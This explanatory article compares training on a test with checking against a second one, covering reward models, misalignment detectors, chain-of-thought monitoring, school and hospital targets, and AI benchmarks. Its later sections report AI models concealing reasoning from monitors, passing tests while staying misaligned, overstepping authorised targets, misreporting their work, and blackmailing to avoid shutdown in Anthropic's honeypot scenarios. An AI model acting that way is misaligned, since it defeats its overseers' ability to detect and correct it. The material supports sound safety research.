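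The normal model from the example with 150 candidates explains why the gold reward rose but not why it later fell. In this model, the winner's expected quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. For this kind of selection that logarithm is approximately K, so true quality should keep growing with √K indefinitely. Since the gold reward eventually declined, the reward models' errors must have been more harmful than independent normal noise.

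Later work has confirmed the hump and cast some doubt on the formula. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that learn from people's preferences without training a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in K, but a quadratic curve in √K fitted about as well, so the results don't establish which equation is right. They also tried correcting for answer length, which a model can easily exploit, but this didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

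*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. It uses the term over-optimisation only when a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. By that definition, the winner among 150 candidates isn't over-optimised, because it is still the best choice available even though its score exaggerates its quality. A developer who sees a gap between two tests can't tell from the gap alone whether to stop optimising or just discount the score.

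### Discarding a model or training it until it passes

In the examples so far, selecting candidates by a score and training on it produced similar curves. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which the results differ sharply. A developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, the aligned share of the models that pass probably stays near 10%.

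The difference comes from an assumption that for every misaligned model that fails the test, there is a very similar misaligned model that passes. Training makes small adjustments, so it will tend to find the one that passes. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. This works well if the question comes as a surprise, but badly if a poster has already advertised the sentence and a large cash prize for translating it.

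Real training probably fixes some models and only hides the failures of others. Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, half of them bad, and a test that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. The test passes 50 bad models and 475 good ones, so if the developer discards the models that fail, 50 of the remaining 525 (9.5%) are bad.

Now suppose the developer keeps all 1,000 and trains the 475 failures until they pass. Of these, 450 are bad. If training really fixes half of those, 225 stay bad. With the 50 bad ones that the test missed, that makes 275, or 27.5% of the total.

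| Share of repairs that are genuine | Bad models among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 27.5% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

Training therefore matches rejection only if about 90% of the repairs are genuine. After training, the test also can't show whether the repairs are genuine, because all 1,000 models pass either way. A developer who rejects the failing models instead knows that nearly half of the models failed and that something is wrong with the training method.

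*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses Bayes' rule to compare selecting models by a test with training on it. The odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of good models' pass rate to bad models' pass rate. In the invented example, the initial odds are 1 to 1 and the pass rates are 95% and 10%, so rejecting the models that fail gives odds of 9.5 to 1. If training makes every model pass, the ratio is 1, and the odds improve only if training also makes more models good. According to the post, training is most promising early on, when a model's values are still forming and it is too weak to fool the test.

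Training also compares better with rejection when the test is poor. If the test caught only 60% of bad models, rejection would leave 29.6% bad among those that pass, and training would match that if 68% of its repairs were genuine. Developers seldom know how good their test is. *calibrating alignment evals* raises a similar problem with safety results in general, since a 97% pass rate means something quite different if the test catches 60% of problems than if it catches 99%.

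A developer with two tests can train on one and reject models with the other. Suppose both tests have the same error rates and their errors are independent. If half the repairs are genuine, training on the first test leaves 27.5% of models bad. Rejecting with the second then leaves 72% of the models, of which 3.8% are bad, a lower share than rejecting with a single test gives. This result depends on the tests staying independent. If training on the first test also teaches the disguised models to pass the second test half the time, 14.6% of the remaining models are bad.

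### What rejection costs, and when it stops working

Discarding models is expensive. In the forum post's example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs five or six full training runs on average to get one that does. The post acknowledges that the odds could be much worse. If only 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, discarding the models that fail raises the aligned share to just 2%. Three independent tests with the original example's error rates would raise the share from 1% to 88%, but the developer would have to train 121 models on average to get one that passes all three. At $10 billion per run, the illustrative price in *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, that would cost about $1.2 trillion.

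Rejecting a bad model also doesn't fix it, so rejection can't help a developer whose method never produces a good one. The reply recommends running the tests on models the developer is prepared to throw away, finding out which training ideas tend to go wrong, and dropping those ideas. It also recommends testing early, when a failure wastes less money and the model is less able to cheat.

The arithmetic requires each new model to be an independent draw, but successive models from one company share data, methods and staff. Suppose the 50% in the invented case describes uncertainty about the method, so that its models are either all good or all bad. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will eventually succeed either way, so if the number of attempts is unknown, the probability that the passing model is bad is still 50%. If the first model passes, the probability that it is bad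 is 9.5%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability is about 65%, because a good method would rarely have produced a failure. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how many failures came before it, which outsiders often don't know.

Repeatedly rejecting candidate models based on a test score gradually becomes a weak form of training. We can roughly estimate how weak from the amount of information the test passes to the model. Choosing one of 150 candidates conveys at most log₂ 150, or about 7 bits, which is far too little to teach a model a new way of cheating. Training doesn't have this limit because it feeds the score back at every adjustment.

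The 7 bits can still do harm if one of the 150 candidates already cheats, because selection will favour it. The limit also applies only if developers carry forward nothing but the winner's identity. Ten rounds, each building on the last winner, can convey 72 bits. A developer who sees all 150 scores and uses them to design the next candidates may learn far more. The forum post acknowledges that real developers search this way, but argues that overfitting to a validation test is in practice a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training objective.

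### Keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward

OpenAI applies the distinction to the chain of thought, the reasoning its models write out before they answer. Automated monitors check it for signs of cheating or bad intentions. If the reward also depends on the chain of thought, a model can get a higher reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts without changing its behavior. The chain of thought is therefore more useful for monitoring when it is not used to determine the reward.

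On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. OpenAI thus wants to train against misbehaviour in a model's actions and keep the model's reasoning as a separate check, much like the developer with two tests.

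Companies have found this rule hard to keep. Before the guidelines appeared, OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models during part of their training. It investigated and found no clear damage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, saying the evidence removed about 80% of its added concern.

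The remaining worry is that training taught a model to hide rare thoughts. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes. Redwood Research imagines that the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, or about 15 in every million episodes overall, and that the grader penalized the model only in those episodes. The model could then learn to stop mentioning the desire without changing OpenAI's general score for how well monitors can read its reasoning. Redwood Research puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%, but the published evidence can't rule it out.

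Anthropic has made the same mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. Even avoiding these errors entirely might not be enough. According to the review of OpenAI's investigation, rewarding a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, and models trained on the outputs of earlier models may inherit their habits of concealment.

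OpenAI has since given this instrument a larger role. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI was proposing monitorability as the main criterion for letting models past a first capability threshold, because monitoring gets harder as models improve. A company would then have a strong incentive to score well on monitorability. Even if it kept graders away from the reasoning, it could still choose, among many training methods, the one with the highest score.

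### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of rejection at the end of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published with the preceding model of the same name in September 2026, reported results from a new test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI had designed the test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

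Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on one test of staying within bounds evidently did not guarantee that the next version would do so.

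OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning, so its decision combined rejection and repair. Any flaws in the base model will carry over, so the next candidate will be far from an independent sample. If the further training directly targets deception and overstepping, passing later will be weaker evidence than passing at the first attempt, for the reasons given in the invented case. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back and acknowledged that its stricter requirements slow down releases. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 Astra.

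Outside evaluators may provide a more independent check. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to training data, intermediate versions of models and records of interventions during training. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. A test of the finished model can't establish this on its own, because a model may pass whether training fixed its failures or taught it to hide them.

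## Schools, hospitals and AI benchmarks checked with a second test

Education researchers faced inflated scores long before AI developers did. When a pupil's promotion or a school's reputation depends on a test, scores usually rise, and researchers then have to work out how much of the rise reflects learning. A common method is to compare the gain with the gain on a second test of the same subject that has no rewards attached. Pupils who have become better readers should score higher on both reading tests, so if only the rewarded score rises, most of the gain is probably specific to that test. Chen and colleagues followed the same design when they kept the Petri audit as a final check on their agents' methods.

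Researchers compare gains rather than score levels because one test may be harder than the other. They usually express each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. If scores rise by 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test and by 0.2 on the other, about a third of the gain carried over.

Checking a test before its scores are rewarded is no substitute for a second test, because of Goodhart's law. The accountability chapter in *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for testing specialists, accepts earlier work showing that evidence gathered when little depends on a test cannot justify using that test to hold schools to account.

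### What can open a gap

Pupils may have seen the questions in advance. They may have learned something that works only on this test, such as recognising the format it always uses for fraction problems. Or their teachers may have spent less time on material the test leaves out. These causes call for different checks, as a simplified table shows.

| Cause of the gain | New questions in the same format | A different test of the same subject | A test of a neglected subject |
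|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | No change |
| Narrow learning | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | No change |
| Effort taken from other subjects | Gain remains | Gain remains | Scores fall |

In the bottom row, the pupils really are better at the tested subject, so a second test of that subject will show the gain but not the loss. Teachers can also move time within a subject, for instance from geometry to arithmetic, and a second maths test will detect this only if it includes enough geometry. Two tests give no information about a failure that neither covers.

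In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2001), Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton classify forms of test preparation by their likely effect on the validity of score gains. Extra teaching produces real learning, while cheating produces none. Shifting teaching time between topics is harder to judge, because its value depends on whether the topics that get less time matter.

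### Kentucky

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test, KIRIS, and rewarded schools that improved on it. A sample of the state's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for their schools. Kentucky had designed KIRIS to measure similar skills, so scores on the two tests should have moved roughly together.

In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared gains on Kentucky's state test with gains on other tests, measuring both in standard deviations.

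| Subject and period | KIRIS | NAEP | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 4th grade, 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 | None |
| Maths, 4th grade, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 28% |
| Maths, 8th grade, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 25% |

A gain of 0.76 in two years would be extraordinary if it were real. Cech (2008) reports in *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* that Koretz later called the state's gains "bogus". That is fair for reading, but about a quarter of the improvement in maths carried over to the second test, and a gain of 0.17 is worthwhile.

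Kentucky's teachers gave a similar explanation in a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. They attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. They reported making broad changes to their teaching as well as preparing students for the test.

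The reading result also depends on the years compared. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that Kentucky's 4th graders improved on the federal reading test between 1994 and 1998. The gain was in doubt for a while because schools had excluded some pupils with disabilities from the 1998 test. A researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Pupils' reading may therefore have improved later than their state scores did. A change in who takes the second test can also distort its results, even when nobody is trying to raise them.

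This timing fits the theory of score inflation, which predicts that state scores will rise faster than NAEP scores particularly in the first years of a new testing programme, when teachers are still learning what the test contains (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026).

Evidence of this kind is surprisingly scarce. Koretz told Cech that education officials had often refused to let researchers check their scores, since a state's schools chief has little to gain from learning that the scores are inflated. Texas is another well-known case. Minority pupils there made large gains on the state test in the 1990s but much smaller ones on NAEP.

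### Chicago

In 1996–97, Chicago introduced an accountability policy that attached serious consequences to reading and maths scores, including holding back pupils who scored too low. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, followed individual pupils' records and found that scores rose sharply compared with both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. But among younger pupils, the policy did not raise scores on a separate state exam that had no such consequences.

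Jacob also looked at which questions pupils had improved on, and the pattern suggested that the gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort. Greater effort complicates the usual interpretation of a gap between scores on the two tests. A pupil who starts concentrating because the test now counts will score higher without having learned anything, but her new score may measure her ability more accurately than the old one did. The state exam, on which she had no reason to concentrate, might then understate what she knows.

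Teachers responded in ways that reading and maths scores could not show. They moved away from low-stakes subjects such as science and social studies, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts when subjects compete for the same hours. They also placed more pupils in special education and made some repeat a grade before the policy required it. The last two responses can change which pupils are counted in an average score, so the average may rise even if nobody's reading improves.

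Some staff changed students' answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for suspicious patterns in Chicago classrooms and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated. Cheating at this rate is serious, but it seems too rare to be the main reason for a citywide rise in scores.

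### Accountability that raised an independent score

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended test-based accountability to the whole United States. Koretz argued that it produced the same score inflation as in Kentucky. Pupils may still have learned more than they would have without the law, but comparing NAEP scores before and after it cannot show whether they did, because the scores might have risen anyway.

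*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) compares states that already had their own accountability systems with states that did not. The law changed much less for the first group, so those states serve as the comparison group. If NAEP scores in the other states rose faster than their earlier trend after the law took effect, and scores in the comparison states did not speed up as much, the difference is an estimate of the law's effect.

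By 2007, the No Child Left Behind Act had raised 4th-grade maths scores on NAEP by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations. Both the weakest and the strongest pupils improved. Maths scores also improved in 8th grade, particularly among groups that had traditionally done badly. There was no evidence that the law affected 4th-grade reading, which it also required states to test. In the expanded version, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), Dee and Jacob again report that the maths gains were largest among younger and disadvantaged pupils.

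The estimate assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have continued on their earlier trends, which nobody can verify. If the estimate is right, the gain reflects real learning, since the schools were not rewarded for NAEP scores. This could be true even if state scores were heavily inflated, for example if they rose by 0.6 while NAEP scores rose by 0.2. It is less clear why maths responded and reading did not. One plausible explanation is that children learn most of their maths at school but pick up much of their reading ability elsewhere, so extra teaching makes more difference in maths.

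### English hospitals and ambulances

From 2001 the English National Health Service gave each of its trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services, an annual star rating. The rating combined about 50 targets, a few of them designated as key. Managers of badly rated trusts faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) found many of the reported improvements that followed impressive.

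The target for emergency departments concerned stays of more than four hours. The share of patients who stayed that long fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. The hospitals supplied these figures, but surveys had also asked patients how long they spent in the department.

| Year | Within four hours, official figure | Within four hours, patients' reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, or 2002/03 for patients | 77% | 69% |
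| 2004/05 | 96% | 77% |

Patients reported an improvement of 8 percentage points, compared with 19 in the official figures. The comparison is rough because the periods in the first row do not match exactly and patients may misjudge how long they waited. Still, it suggests that a substantial part of the improvement was real. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, also found that patients were more satisfied when they spent less time in the department.

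Doctors and inspectors described how hospitals could produce the rest. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while performance was being measured. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

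From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became a key part of the star rating in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. The evidence of manipulation came from the distribution of recorded times. Accurately recorded response times should become gradually less common as they get longer. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. The example Bevan and Hood show has a spike at the eight-minute limit and a shortage of times just above it. An auditor with the individual records can look for this pattern without a second test.

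Services also had leeway in defining an emergency, and the share of calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. The rules sometimes led crews to give patients in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases that fell into the target category.

The fall in waiting times for planned treatment looks more genuine. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 10% of those on the lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. None of those three had star ratings. Auditors spot-checked 41 English trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but deliberate misreporting at only three. Even if the auditors missed several cases of deliberate misreporting, falsified lists probably don't explain the whole difference between England and its neighbours.

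In Bevan and Hood's most serious example, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for *new* eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The reported waiting times for new patients may have been accurate, and a survey of those patients would have confirmed them. The harm came to light because staff had filled in incident forms for all patients, whether or not a target applied to them.

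Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine or how much damage offset it, because the government never audited the figures systematically. They don't recommend abandoning targets, since the alternatives have failings too. They suggest independent audits of the data, more visits in person, and some uncertainty about when and how inspectors will check. That uncertainty would prevent hospitals from hiring extra staff only for the week being measured.

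### Removing gender bias from word embeddings

An early AI example comes from word embeddings, which language software relied on before today's large models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Embeddings trained on news articles also pick up stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a direction in the vectors that separates "he" from "she", and measured a word's bias by how far it lies along that direction. "Nurse" lies towards "she", although its meaning doesn't specify a gender.

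The repair follows directly from the measure. If *w* is the word's vector and *g* is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, the corrected vector is

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The remaining bias of the adjusted vector w′ is w′ · g = w · g − (w · g)(g · g) = 0, because g · g = 1. The method therefore removes all of the measured bias, regardless of the word's other properties. It also helped on a different test, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to rate analogies produced by the embedding. The share rated as stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%.

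*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) checked the repair with two other tests. The first took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and used an algorithm to sort their vectors into two groups without any information about gender. The groups matched the original leanings 99.9% of the time before the repair and 92.5% afterwards, when chance would give 50%. The second test trained a classifier on some of the biased words and used it to predict the leanings of others. The repair lowered its accuracy only from 98% to 89%. Measured by how far the scores exceeded chance, the bias fell by about 15% on the first test and 19% on the second.

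In an invented example of how this can happen, each word has just two numbers, and the first is its position along the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| Receptionist | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Engineer | (0.4, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Mechanic | (0.3, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

The first number is now zero for every word, but the second still separates the stereotypically female jobs from the stereotypically male ones. In the real embedding, "nurse" remained close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so software that uses the vectors could still learn to treat these words alike. No test items had leaked and no effort had moved elsewhere, so the only problem was that the fix was narrow. The fix would have completely repaired a system that relied only on the gender direction, so whether its narrowness matters depends on the use.

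### Fresh maths problems

OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems, in 2021, and it became a standard test of reasoning. Since the problems are on the internet, models may have been trained on them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues therefore had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty, without help from AI. They called the set GSM1k and initially kept it private.

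Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, according to the revised version of the paper. The first version reported a largest drop of 13 points. Several model families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how readily each model could reproduce the old problems word for word. Models that did this more easily tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that questions had leaked into their training data. But the relationship was only moderate, and some models with large gaps showed little sign of memorisation. Their developers may have trained them on very similar problems, or picked the version that happened to score best on GSM8K.

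A small gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the old problems. A strong model may have seen all of them and still solve new ones equally well, because it has learned the mathematics. GSM1k also imitates GSM8K so closely that it can't show whether a model is good only at short word problems with a single numerical answer. Researchers would need a quite different maths test to find that out.

### Leaderboards and coding tests

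Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The questions keep changing, so a developer can't simply memorise them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, describes other ways to get a high rating. Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Luck can affect which version scores best. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, they received ratings 17 points apart.

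"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tests what a company can gain from access to the leaderboard's conversations. Training one model with increasing amounts of this data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related automatic test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, did not improve. The paper treats this as evidence of overfitting, but a model can become more pleasant and useful to talk to without gaining academic knowledge. A better second test would be to ask new people, on a different site, which answers they prefer. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed parts of the analysis.

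Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* that in April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, where it briefly ranked second. The version the public could download was different. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking and revised its rules.

Ferrara compares Meta's case with the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. A team at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Repeating the laboratory test with the same equipment, however carefully, would have produced another pass. The two cases are otherwise rather different, since Meta had sent another version of its model, which did not need to detect anything.

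The most prominent recent check in coding is an audit of the test itself. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair 500 real faults in open-source software and uses automatic tests to decide whether each repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the company had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

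Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, while leaked problems make them look better. Together, the two defects can also make very high scores misleading. About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. If each of these accepts only repairs that include some detail the problem never mentions, an excellent programmer who had never seen the original repairs would score about 84%. A model could score much higher only by guessing the details or remembering them, so a higher score near the top of the scale would be better evidence of memory than of skill.

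New problems with better tests would fix both defects, but the benchmark would still count any repair that passed the tests as a success. A developer who trained for that score could end up with a model whose code works but is hard for anyone else to maintain. New problems scored the same way would not reveal this, just as a survey of new eye patients would not have found the people whose follow-up appointments the hospital had cancelled.

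## Experiments that train a model on one evaluation's scenarios

Schools in Kentucky and hospitals in England changed many things at once, so researchers had to work out afterwards how much of each gain was real. An AI developer can instead run an experiment, training copies of one model on different data and comparing them on two tests, only one of which the data was written to resemble. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did this while trying to stop Claude from blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

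### The blackmail test

In the test, the model works as an email agent at a fictional company. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, gives it a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails it reads show that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. One model wrote in its reasoning that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve American interests, called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and decided to use the affair anyway. Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame somebody for a crime.

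Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect. Or the model might have filled the gap left by chat-based safety training with habits from internet text, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the scenario as a story about some other AI, to which its training as Claude applies less. But it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. They also ran a scaled-down version of the safety training on a smaller model, and misbehaviour fell slightly before levelling off early.

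If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen during that run. The run is weaker evidence against blackmail being a side effect of training for other skills, because it focused on safety data.

### Training on close imitations of the test

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate scenarios much like the honeypots, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the unethical option and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. But the average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing responses with Anthropic's preference model, which predicts the answers people will like, was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at assessing how an agent should behave.

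The examples showed what to do but barely explained why. In one, an AI that assesses damaged ship propellers learns that staff want it to sabotage a rival system. The AI writes at length about the rival's faults and its own goals, then declines in a couple of sentences.

For the next attempt, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the responses. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training Sonnet 4 on the responses, which contained much more ethical reasoning. In one, an AI noted that its employer was judging it by an unfair measure, but concluded that falsifying the data would still be wrong and that it should object through proper channels.

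The table shows these results alongside those from a different dataset in which the model advises people. Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure text.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% | – |
| Similar scenarios, model avoids the bait | 30 million | 15% | 32% |
| Similar scenarios, model reasons about values | About 30 million | 3% | 86% |
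| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% | 95% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% | 95% |

The model trained on 85 million tokens showed almost no misalignment on the honeypots, but training on the imitation scenarios did not reduce misalignment on Anthropic's wider automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider the method risky.

They make an exception for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to break its rules. Training on a test that uses the trick is sensible because the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix. The blackmail test is different because its few scenarios represent how a model behaves whenever its goals conflict with what people want. A developer may not know in advance whether a fault is narrow, and a wider held-out test is one way to find out.

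### Advice to people facing dilemmas

The best alternative that Kutasov and colleagues found was a set of conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect a larger part of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the wait for approval. The existing limit was set after an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new limit, asks what went wrong in that incident and suggests ways to speed up approvals instead.

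These conversations involve no tools and no threat to the AI, but training on 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of imitation scenarios. In the Kyle scenario, a model trained on them considered five options, including blackmail and telling management about the affair. It decided to comply because the company's leaders had approved the wipe.

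The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the wider audit. Since the audit was sensitive enough to detect this improvement, the failure of the imitation scenarios is less likely to be due to an insensitive audit.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude wrote and revised the users' questions, answered them, and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues didn't have Claude rewrite the answers, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Leaving the questions unrevised made no clear difference.

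Without the rewriting, the advice data did slightly worse on the honeypots than the simplest imitation scenarios (19% against 15%), so distance from the test is evidently not enough to make training data effective. The cause of the better audit result is less clear. The 85-million-token dataset also contained reasoning about values, so such reasoning alone can't explain the difference. But the advice answers had been rewritten based on the constitution, while the imitation scenarios had gone through a different process. Applying the same rewriting to the imitation scenarios would help show whether the improvement carried over because of the change of setting or the better answers.

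The audit also has limits as an outside measure. Anthropic built it, and the comparison used an older version. It covers far more kinds of behaviour than the honeypots do, but a failure that neither covers could have become more or less common.

### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model had learned about AI systems before its safety training began. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, as well as stories about AI systems that behave admirably. They then trained a model on these texts the way models learn from internet text, and gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

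Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, a 71% reduction. The 19% isn't directly comparable with the 22% in the table, because it covers only blackmail and these models had received much less safety training than the finished Sonnet 4. Training on documents took far more text than training on advice. One collection of more than 300 million tokens reduced blackmail from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more text.

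Adding about 12,000 stories to an earlier set of documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described ordinary, difficult conversations in which an AI set healthy boundaries or stayed calm. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this emphasis on psychological health helped, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well.

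A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the document better also tended to blackmail less, and they take this as evidence that the models had partly absorbed its content. But better recall may not be the cause, because training on more documents could improve recall and reduce blackmail separately. A gap also persisted between what the models said Claude believes and what they said they believe themselves. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods, showed the same gap.

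### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

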